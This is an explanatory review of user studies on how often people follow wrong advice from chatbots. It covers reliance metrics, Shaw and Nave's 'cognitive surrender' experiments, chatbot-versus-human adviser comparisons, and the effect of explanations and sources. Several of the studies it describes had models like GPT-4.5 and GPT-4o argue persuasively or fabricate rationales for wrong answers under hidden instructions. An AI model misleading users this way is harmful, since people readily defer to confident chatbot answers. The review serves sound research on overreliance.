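# Overreliance on Advice from Large Language Models in Recent User Studies

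## What overreliance is and how experiments measure it

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Researchers studied the problem in aviation and medicine long before chatbots existed. Since 2023, much of the work has focused on large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language, such as the model behind ChatGPT. In the usual experiment, a chatbot gives participants wrong advice and researchers count how often the participants follow it.

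In each trial of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a psychology student chooses between two answers to a question on physics, probability, logic or general facts and marks on a slider how sure they are. The questions are hard, and 90 students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly below chance. The student then spends up to five minutes talking to "an advisor" in what looks like a messaging app. The advisor is GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, with hidden instructions to argue for one of the two answers as persuasively as it can and permission to make things up. The student, who has read a warning that the advisor may be wrong, answers the question again after the conversation. In one exchange that Jones and colleagues reproduce, the chatbot talked a participant out of a correct answer after arguing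 for the right answer in four earlier conversations.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Participants overrely when they accept incorrect advice, and underrely when they start with a wrong answer and keep it despite correct advice.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is what people do with advice, while trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as "a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party". Either can occur without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best choice available.

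Experiments that record both find a loose connection. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between people's ratings of their own trust and reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Some of the students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues talked to a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer four times running, and they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Asked at the end how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, they gave it 2.5 out of 7. Yet on the fifth question they had come round to its answer 61% of the time. (On that question the chatbot was arguing for the right answer in about half the cases, so only part of this was overreliance.)

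People can also report trust that doesn't affect their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. Surveys of trust in chatbots are therefore weak evidence about how often people will follow a wrong answer.

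### Two trial designs

In the simplest trial, participants see the question and the advice together and give one answer. Researchers estimate the advice's effect by comparing these answers with those of a group that worked without AI, called the no-AI baseline. This comparison can show the average effect, but it cannot show whether a particular person who gave the wrong answer took it from the chatbot or would have given it anyway.

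In the alternative design, used in the opening example, people answer first, then see the advice, then can revise their answer, so each person's first answer serves as their baseline. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats access to this prior judgement as a necessary assumption for reliance research. With it, researchers can work out how well someone would have done by combining their own judgement with the AI's in the best possible way, and compare that with how well they actually did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty used this two-step design and four showed the advice from the start, with some using both.

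The two-step design differs from everyday use because few people write down an answer before they open ChatGPT. Doing so may make them think harder or cling to what they wrote. If it does, two-step trials will understate how often people accept wrong advice when they see it before forming a view. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, came closer to everyday use by letting participants choose whether to consult the chatbot.

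### Where the wrong advice comes from

LLMs often make mistakes on their own, but some researchers insert errors deliberately so that many participants encounter them at a controlled point. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, put plausible falsehoods into the replies of a chatbot built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. They had 77 people use it for a quiz about survival equipment, an article summary and a trip plan, and measured overreliance by the extent to which the falsehoods appeared in each participant's finished work. The errors in *Is That Clear?* (2026) were smaller. Each participant received three LLM responses, two of which broke a single constraint of the task.

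Other researchers have the model write the advice, following instructions that the participant never sees. Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 which answer to defend, and Shaw and Nave used hidden prompts to make their chatbot accurate on some questions and faulty on others. Unlike a fixed script, such a chatbot can reply to whatever the participant asks. But it may argue harder than a model that has made a mistake, or it may argue badly because some false positions are difficult to defend. Jones and colleagues show a conversation in which the advisor has trouble keeping its argument coherent.

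Researchers can also use real mistakes by running the system on a pool of questions in advance and keeping some that it gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues did this in 2023 with an older kind of AI, a support vector machine (a statistical classifier) that sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. The classifier was right about 86% of the time, but each participant saw 16 reviews chosen so that it was wrong on eight. Participants were not told how accurate it was.

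An experiment that adds many errors to the advice estimates how likely people are to accept an error when shown one. The number of errors people accept in daily use also depends on how often the model makes them, which changes with each new model.

### What the measures count

The plainest measure is the follow rate, which some papers call agreement:

follow rate = final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers

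The override rate covers the remaining cases, where the final answer differs from the advice:

override rate = 1 − follow rate

Researchers usually calculate follow and override rates separately for right and wrong advice. The most common measure of overreliance is how often people follow wrong advice. They can avoid the error by overriding the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw advice without an explanation correctly overrode it in 40.0% of the trials where it was wrong.

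Numerical answers allow a finer measure, the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 200, is advised 300 and settles on 240 has moved 40 of the 100 points toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.38 for one AI adviser in a forecasting task, so people moved a little over a third of the way toward its advice. The ratio is undefined when the first guess equals the advice and unstable when the two are close. It also doesn't measure whether the advice was good.

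Follow rates have a deeper problem, which is coincidence. A person may give the same answer as the chatbot because they had already reached it. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by setting aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and computing two ratios from the rest:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

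relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the classifier's prediction without an explanation had a RAIR of 29.59% and an RSR of 71.87%. They mostly kept their own answer, even when it was wrong and the classifier was right.

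An invented example shows why the pair is useful. Two groups each answer 100 two-option questions. Each group gets half of them right at first, then sees advice that is right half the time, with each of the four combinations of right or wrong answer and right or wrong advice occurring 25 times. Everyone keeps an answer that the advice confirms.

| Invented data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
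| Kept an answer that the advice confirmed | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Changed a wrong answer to match correct advice | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Changed a right answer to match wrong advice | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Follow rate | 75% | 75% |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| RSR | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Final answers correct | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

The follow rate is the same in both groups, although the advice helped Group A and badly hurt Group B. The measured rate of overreliance also depends heavily on the definition. Group A agreed with 30 of the 50 pieces of wrong advice, a rate of 60%, but on 25 of those 30 questions its members had chosen the same wrong answer unaided. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases where wrong advice replaced a right answer. By that definition, Group A overrelied on 5 of the other 25 questions, which its members had answered correctly unaided, a rate of 20%. Raees and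 Papangelis found the literature evenly split, with ten papers judging the final answers alone and ten using the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Rates from different papers cannot be compared without knowing which definition each paper used.

Even a change of answer is imperfect evidence of influence, because people who are guessing may guess differently the second time. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of such a switch as (1 − c) ÷ 2, where c is the person's confidence in their first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone with no idea. The fifth question in their experiment was always one the student felt unsure about. Average confidence was 21%, so about 40% of students would be expected to switch by chance. In comparison, 61% of the students whose chatbot had misled them four times sided with it.

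Accepting wrong advice can also be sensible. If a model is right nine times in ten, the user is right six times in ten, and the user cannot tell when the model is wrong, the user does best by always following it, and will then accept every error it makes. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their measure to tasks where many of the errors follow a pattern that a person could learn to spot. They call reliance appropriate only if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Their participants who saw advice without explanations did not meet this standard, judging 55.50% of the reviews correctly before seeing the advice and 53.94% afterwards.

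### From cockpits and human advisers to chatbots

Two older lines of research supplied most of these ideas. In the 1990s, engineers and psychologists studying operators of automated equipment coined the term automation bias, meaning following an automated aid without adequate checking. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described misuse and disuse of automation as opposite failures. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) equate these with overreliance and underreliance in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey synthesized research from aviation, medicine and the military. They traced failures to check to limited attention, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts, and found that operators skipped checks most often when they had a lot to attend to. Psychologists studying human advice worked separately, using what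 they called the judge-advisor system, in which one person, the judge, makes a decision after hearing from another, the advisor. The two-step trial comes from this research, which also found that judges lean more on advisors with a good record.

The two lines of research came together when experiments began to test advice from computers. Experiments in the 2010s found people too wary of algorithms in some settings and too ready to follow them in others. Studies of AI advice multiplied around 2020, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that most of them used systems that output a single label, such as "fake" or "genuine". The first studies of reliance on LLMs, in 2023 and 2024, used a similar format and asked people to judge whether factual statements were true or false. By 2026, Jones and colleagues and Liu and colleagues were studying whole conversations. The choice of participants has changed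 more slowly. In 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or online crowd workers.

### Conversations without a single right answer

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the inherited measures are poorly suited to LLMs. Follow rates and switches require one recommendation, one moment of decision and a known correct answer. An LLM asked to choose between two options may argue for both. A user may accept its reasoning but reject its conclusion, or the reverse, and it is unclear whether either counts as reliance. An LLM can also influence a user over many messages, as when an early suggestion shapes what the user asks next. Advice about a career or a relationship may have no correct answer to score against.

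They propose measuring how much of a model's text survives into the user's final version, tracking what the user adopts from one message to the next, and recording whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions. Where no answer key exists, they would define overreliance as relying on the LLM and failing to get the result one wanted, which might mean checking outcomes weeks later. This definition covers many more uses, but luck can affect the measurement, since sound advice sometimes turns out badly.

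Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of harm outside the laboratory still consists largely of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of good measures. In 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, they found that the number of incidents involving overreliance on AI of all kinds rose as AI spread, and that these incidents remained a sustained share of the total. Three LLMs classified the reports, and a report was counted only if all three agreed. The database includes only incidents that people notice and report, so it cannot show how often such incidents occur.

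Liu and colleagues logged participants' clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting during the task, because a finished answer does not show whether someone relied on the chatbot after thinking about it or complied blindly. Participants who overrelied more tended to skip the task instructions at the start and to paste in whole sections of the chatbot's text. The researchers still had to plant errors to identify who had overrelied.

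## How often people follow wrong answers, and how much of that the chatbot causes

In January 2026, Shaw and Nave, researchers at the Wharton School, reported three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. People who asked a chatbot for help usually accepted its answer, right or wrong, and in the first experiment they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. The chatbot caused far fewer errors than that figure suggests, because many participants would have given the same wrong answers without it.

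Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. In the theory behind the term, Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, which people can use to support their own reasoning or replace it.

### The three experiments

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly, and finding the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

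Participants with access to AI had a chat window next to each puzzle. It ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and they could ask it anything or ignore it. For each puzzle, a randomly chosen hidden prompt made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale either way. The chatbot presented the wrong answers confidently. Participants then typed one final answer, and they did not have to give an answer before opening the chat.

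The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. Shaw and Nave gave 121 of them the puzzles alone and the other 238 the puzzles with the chat window. The second group opened the window on 54.4% of the puzzles where the chatbot was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

Participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with AI solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

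The chatbot also made people more confident. At the end of the session, people rated their overall confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average with the chatbot and 65.3% without it. Some of this extra confidence was justified, since the chatbot group solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaging those with right and wrong advice, which was about five points more than the group without AI. But the increase in confidence was about twice the increase in accuracy, and confidence was not significantly lower among people whose chatbot had been wrong more often. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which also occurs when the advice is wrong.

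#### Time pressure

In the second experiment, all 485 participants had the chat window on every puzzle except one, which was randomly placed and served as the no-AI baseline. Shaw and Nave gave 228 of them 30 seconds per puzzle and counted an answer as wrong if time ran out. The other 257 had no time limit. The time limit cut accuracy on the no-AI puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%.

Participants in Shaw and Nave's study opened the chat slightly less often under time pressure, on 49.9% of puzzles compared with 53.9%, although Shaw and Nave had expected people in a hurry to rely on the chatbot more. Under time pressure, participants followed wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3% compared with 74.6%) and right answers less often (67.4% compared with 80.3%). The time limit had no statistically significant effect on how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

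Time pressure had a clearer effect on people who rejected wrong advice. Shaw and Nave pooled the data from all three experiments and looked at trials on which someone had consulted a faulty chatbot. Participants rejected the wrong answer and found the right one on 19.7% of these trials, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer on 7.1%. Under time pressure the figures were 6.2% and 13.8%, so most people who distrusted the chatbot still failed to solve the puzzle. (Some of them may simply have run out of time.)

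A correct chatbot made up for much of the time pressure. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, those with 30 seconds solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People with unlimited time and no AI solved 46.9%.

#### Rewards and feedback

The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would help people resist wrong advice. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online. Of these, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 got neither rewards nor feedback.

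The combination raised the override rate for wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. It also slightly raised the rate at which people followed right advice, from 87.6% to 92.2%. People were therefore judging the advice better rather than distrusting everything the chatbot wrote. They still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers, even though the feedback repeatedly exposed errors during the session.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback because the same people received both. This matters in practice because an employer can reward accuracy, but someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a diagnosis rarely finds out right away that the answer was wrong.

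### How many of the errors the chatbot caused

The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones the puzzles already suggest. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Is the cognitive reflection test a measure of both reflection and intuition?*, say that every item on the test reliably prompts a particular wrong answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. If all of those errors were the tempting answer, 54.2% of their answers matched the chatbot's wrong advice without their having seen it. The rate at which participants followed wrong advice, 79.8%, is about 26 points higher.

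The number of right answers lost gives a more direct estimate of the harm, since Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random. Three lines of arithmetic connect it to the follow rate:

wrong advice followed, as a share of all trials with a faulty chatbot = 0.528 × 0.798 = 0.421

right answers lost per trial = 0.458 − 0.315 = 0.143

right answers lost per trial on which the person opened the chat = 0.143 ÷ 0.528 = 0.271

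Participants thus followed wrong advice on about 42% of all trials with a faulty chatbot, roughly three times the net loss of 14.3 points. When they consulted the chatbot, they gave its wrong answer on about 80 of every 100 trials. The chatbot caused about 27 of those errors, and participants would probably have gotten the other 53 or so wrong anyway.

Shaw and Nave's standard errors imply a loss of roughly 10 to 19 points per trial, or 18 to 36 points per trial in which the person consulted the chatbot. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because these standard errors treat each person's seven answers as independent.

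#### What the estimate assumes

The 27-point figure rests on the assumption that the chat window had no effect on people who left it closed. The second experiment offers some support for this. Shaw and Nave called the 170 participants who opened the chat at most once "Independents". With no time limit, Independents solved 51.5% of the puzzles, not significantly different from the 46.9% on the no-AI puzzle. Their results also did not differ significantly by whether the unused chatbot would have been right or wrong.

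But Independents were a self-selected group, and they scored higher than other participants on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking. They might have done even better with no chat window on the screen. Nave seems to doubt the assumption too. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, he argued that the "mere existence" of AI changes how people use intuition and deliberation. If he is right and an available chatbot makes people think less even when they don't consult it, part of the 14.3-point loss comes from trials on which participants didn't open the chat, and 27 is too high.

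The 27-point estimate also measures only the net change in right answers. It leaves out people who switched from one wrong answer to another, and it subtracts anyone who found the right answer by arguing with a chatbot that was wrong. The chatbot therefore changed more answers than the estimate shows, although the extra changes did not lower the total score.

It is also an average over only the trials in which people chose to ask for help. People who solved a puzzle easily may not have opened the chat, and wrong advice might have affected them differently if it had appeared without their asking.

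#### Compared with what

Comparing trials with right and wrong advice in the same experiment suggests that the chatbot had a much larger influence. Accuracy was 71.0% with right advice and 31.5% with wrong advice, a gap of 39.5 points. People opened the chat on about 53.6% of these trials, and dividing by that share gives a gap of about 74 points per consulted trial. This calculation does not use the no-AI group. Everyone in it had the chat window, so it needs no assumption about the effect of an unopened one.

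The two results are compatible. Compared with having no AI, right advice added about 46 points per consulted trial and wrong advice removed about 27, together accounting for almost all of the gap. People's answers depended heavily on the chatbot's advice, but they would have failed more than half of these puzzles on their own, so they had more to gain from right advice than to lose from wrong advice.

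Shaw and Nave's main measure of cognitive surrender is the difference between right and wrong advice, for which they report a Cohen's h of 0.81. (Cohen's h is a standardised difference between two proportions, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large.) The same formula gives about 0.30 for wrong advice compared with no AI. Their abstract reports the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice separately, and the loss is the better measure of how much damage a faulty chatbot does.

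The experiment with rewards and feedback shows how far the follow rate and the damage can diverge.

| Condition | Wrong advice followed, when consulted | Solved without AI | Solved with right advice | Solved with wrong advice | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 79.8% | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 25.2 points | 14.3 points |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 80.0% | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 26.1 points | 11.7 points |
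| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 57.7% | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 16.8 points | 18.7 points |

Rewards and feedback cut the follow rate by 22 points, but the loss from wrong advice was 18.7 points with them and 11.7 without. That increase could be due to chance, because each person answered only one puzzle without AI, which makes the no-AI figures imprecise. Still, the table does not show that rewards and feedback made the chatbot's errors less harmful. They made people better at the puzzles in general, including the one they answered without AI, so people had more right answers to lose.

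Access to a chatbot helps only if the chatbot is accurate enough. In the first experiment, people with the chat window would have done as well as people without it if the chatbot had been right on about 36% of the puzzles. It was right on about half, so on average it helped. In the third experiment, the break-even point was about 31% without rewards and feedback and about 53% with them. People who received both solved 63.3% of the puzzles with the chatbot available and 64.2% without it, so a chatbot that was right half the time did not help them. In general, the better people are at a task, the more accurate an AI has to be to improve their results.

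Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people adopted the chatbot's incorrect answers "over 80% of the time", but the rate was 79.8% in the first experiment and 73.2% in the pooled data. More importantly, the description leaves out how many people would have given those answers without AI, so a listener could easily conclude that the chatbot had misled four people in five.

The term "surrender" is also too broad, because Shaw and Nave apply it to any trial in which someone consults a faulty chatbot and gives its answer. That includes a person who thinks for a minute, arrives at 10 cents, and then gets the same figure from the chatbot. Such a person checked their answer against a second source, and the check failed. The data do not show how many of the 73.2% fit this description.

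Testing a chatbot that gives an unusual wrong answer, such as 25 cents for the ball, would largely separate its influence from people's own mistakes. Hardly anyone would arrive at that answer alone, so the chatbot would have caused nearly every match. People might also accept the answer less often, because it would contradict their first thought instead of confirming it. Shaw and Nave's follow rates may therefore be a poor guide to how people treat errors that don't already look right to them.

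### Who follows wrong advice

In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more willing to open the chat and accept what it wrote. A participant one standard deviation above average on a short trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Trust predicted following in the second experiment too. In the pooled data, more trusting people's results improved more with correct advice and worsened more with wrong advice.

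However, Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so someone may have reported trusting the chatbot because they had just accepted six of its answers. Random assignment can't rule this out, because participants weren't randomly assigned different levels of trust.

By contrast, people who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were less likely to follow wrong answers. In the first experiment, those one standard deviation above average had about a quarter of the average scorer's odds of doing so. The relationship did not appear in the second experiment, but it did in the pooled data. Coincidental agreement with the chatbot probably exaggerates this result. People who reason well solve more of these puzzles unaided, so they are less likely to reach the tempting wrong answer on their own and look as if they followed advice.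 The gap between people's results with right and wrong advice is a better test, since it depends on how much the chatbot's answer changes those results. The gap was still smaller for people with higher scores, but intelligence narrowed it by less than trust widened it.

The questionnaire on enjoying effortful thinking showed a weaker pattern. In the first experiment, people who scored high on it opened the chat less often and did better when the chatbot was wrong. But among people who opened the chat, high scorers were not reliably better at rejecting wrong answers.

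### Whether people defer to AI or to any adviser

Shaw and Nave had no human adviser in their experiments, so they could not test whether people defer to chatbots in particular. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) argues that cognitive surrender is a new name for what philosophers call epistemic deference, which means accepting someone else's judgment without working it out oneself, as a patient does with a doctor's diagnosis or a manager does with a colleague who sounds sure. The paper predicts that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would produce the same high follow rates and inflated confidence. It adds that trust predicts deference to any authority, and argues that no third system of thought is needed if AI differs only in being faster and always available.

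They do not dispute the measurements, which they call important. They also have a stake in the argument, since they favour a competing theory in which AI is a "System 0" that filters information before people start to think. They offer no experiment to support their prediction, but a simple one would be to have a person send the same right and wrong answers through Shaw and Nave's chat window. Several other researchers have compared chatbots with human advisers, although on different tasks.

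#### The same advice under two labels

In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) isolated the effect of the adviser's identity by keeping the advice the same and changing only the name attached to it. At the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023, 118 undergraduates answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects. They spread their confidence over the four options, saw the advice, adjusted their confidence and then learned the right answer. All of the advice came from GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, but Zhang told some students that it came from an "AI chatbot" and others that it came from an "expert".

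Zhang predicted that students would give more weight to advice labelled as coming from a chatbot than from an expert. The average weight was about 0.03 higher for the chatbot, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from about 0.14 in favour of the chatbot to 0.09 in favour of the expert, compared with a typical weight of around 0.3. The result rules out a very large preference for either label, but not a moderate one.

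Students in this experiment gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved, and Zhang calculates that they would have scored higher by trusting it more. The two-step design and a scoring system that heavily penalised confident errors probably both encouraged caution.

The date also matters, because ChatGPT was five months old at the time. Students who had already used chatbots gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from a chatbot, but prior use made no significant difference when the label was "expert". Participants in a similar comparison today would have years of experience with much better models, so the chatbot label might increase the weight they give to advice.

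#### A human posing as a chatbot

An experiment from the same year found a far larger difference. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, had 48 people in France answer 20 questions about wilderness survival in a messaging app. On about half the questions, the assistant challenged whatever answer the participant had given, sometimes with a hint, and offered a chance to change it. People changed their answers 63.7% of the time when a chatbot called COCCO challenged them and 31% of the time when a man called Hugo did.

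An experimenter, not an AI, sent COCCO's messages, using the same script for both assistants. The experiment therefore shows how people treat something they believe is a chatbot, but doesn't measure how persuasive an LLM is. Because the assistant challenged both right and wrong answers, the experiment also measures all changes of answer, not just switches to wrong ones.

The gap between COCCO and Hugo was widest when the assistant gave no reason. People then changed half of their answers with COCCO and 12.8% with Hugo. When the assistant volunteered a hint, they changed 72.6% with COCCO and 47% with Hugo. Participants also asked COCCO for hints about three times as often as Hugo. They wrote longer messages to Hugo and admitted doubt more often. They also explained their choices to Hugo, which they almost never did with COCCO. The two groups later gave similar ratings of how much the assistant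 had influenced them.

The two assistants differed in more than the label. COCCO replied in about two seconds with stock phrases, while Hugo took about 12 seconds, varied his wording and made small typing errors. Hugo's profile identified him as a researcher on the team running the experiment, so participants may have read his challenges as a test of whether they would stand firm.

People talking to COCCO may have made the opposite guess, that the researchers were testing a chatbot and wanted them to go along with it. Amiot and colleagues reject this explanation because the people who followed COCCO the most thought that doing so had hurt their scores. But this doesn't rule it out, since someone who complies to please the researchers can also believe that complying lowers their score. The sample was also small, with the 404 challenges coming from just 24 people in each group.

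#### Chatbots and fellow students

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) compared real advice from GPT-4 with real advice from other students. Students at a laboratory in Japan read 30 news articles, some written wholly or partly by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and estimated what percentage of each article a human had written. Half of them then saw an estimate from GPT-4, and the other half saw another student's first estimate. The students who saw GPT-4's estimates moved further towards the advice, although the advice in the two groups was of similar quality. Their estimates also improved more, so it is hard to call their extra reliance a mistake.

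The source of the advice affected both whether students revised their estimates and by how much, while its quality affected only the size of the revision. Fu and Hanaki conclude that people first decide whether to accept advice based on who gives it, then consider its content.

A preference for GPT-4 over a randomly chosen fellow student does not show that people generally prefer AI to humans. Another student knows no more about the articles than the participant does, while a language model might well seem good at recognising machine-written text. In Zhang's study, the human adviser was supposedly an expert, and any preference for AI was too small to detect.

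How much people follow advice also depends on the type of question. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), which predates ChatGPT, people responded more to AI advice on questions about art, cities and census data, and more to human advice when judging whether a remark was sarcastic. A 2019 experiment by Castelo and colleagues, cited by Fu and Hanaki, may explain this. People relied less on algorithms for tasks they regarded as subjective, though making an algorithm seem more human could remove the difference. People are therefore probably most willing to defer to a machine on tasks like Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which have numerical answers.

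#### Decisions about money and honesty

Comparisons of human and language model advice are mixed on questions without a right answer. Maier and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Leib and colleagues in which advice to behave dishonestly increased dishonesty by a similar amount whether it was written by a human or a language model older than ChatGPT. They also cite Babin and Chauhan, who found in 2026 that people playing economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it.

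In a donation experiment using ChatGPT-5.5, a 2026 model, people divided a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The average gifts were £25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice, and did not differ significantly. The two advisers recommended similar amounts, averaging £36.70 when the chatbot suggested an amount and £35.90 for the human, so the result does not show that people defer equally to both. An experiment can reveal deference only if the advice moves people away from what they would have done anyway.

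The result is also harder to interpret because only 64% of the participants who talked to a person believed that they had. Maier and colleagues repeated the analysis with just those participants and again found no difference in donations. As chatbots become more fluent, researchers will find it harder to convince participants in online experiments that they are talking to a human.

These experiments partly support Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues' argument about epistemic deference. People defer to human advisers too, and Zhang, who kept the advice constant, could not detect an effect of the label. But people seem to rely more on an AI than on a stranger with no obvious expertise, at least for factual questions. None of the experiments compares a chatbot with a trusted doctor or colleague, the cases the argument depends on.

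Even if people defer equally to a chatbot and a person each time they ask, they may ask the chatbot more often. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who had spent a week asking chatbots for advice were more comfortable turning to a chatbot than to friends (by about 0.6 standard deviations), acquaintances or subject-matter experts (by about 0.7). These ratings do not show whom people went on to ask. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the accuracy of participants who opened the chat more often followed the chatbot's much more closely.

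## What explanations do to the acceptance of wrong answers

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short rationale with every answer, including the wrong ones. Ordinary chatbots also usually add supporting details to factual answers and write out the steps for maths questions. Many researchers expected explanations to protect people from errors, because someone who can see the reasoning behind an answer can look for a flaw in it.

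Explanations mostly fell short of expectations in experiments with older AI systems. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

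Many of the explanations in that older research were meant to show how a system had reached its output, for example by highlighting the words that most influenced it. An LLM's explanation gives reasons for the answer, and it may have little to do with how the model produced it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which match what the model computed. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in the answer.

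### The same answer with and without reasons

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study from June 2024. Sixteen people each answered three questions using ChatGPT with GPT-4o, thinking aloud as they worked. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the person submitted the wrong answer. Nine of the 16 people took its explanations as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answers, while others firmly rejected that idea.

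The participants then answered the same questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT for a step-by-step explanation or telling it that it was wrong. They submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, so the extra conversation raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Participants said that explanations, sources and contradictions had affected how much they relied on ChatGPT, and Kim and colleagues studied these three features in a larger experiment.

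In August 2024, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 adults in the United States online. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with one response from "Theta", a fictional assistant which they described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. They prepared the responses in advance, using GPT-4o to write the explanations and Perplexity AI, a search engine built on LLMs, to find the sources. To get an explanation for a wrong answer, they asked GPT-4o why that answer was correct.

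Theta's answer could be right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. Participants could open the links, but Kim and colleagues asked them not to search the internet themselves. The researchers did not tell participants that half of Theta's answers were wrong, and gave them no feedback on whether their own answers or Theta's were correct.

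| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Rating of Theta's justification when wrong (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Had a follow-up question when Theta was wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

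Explanations increased users' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

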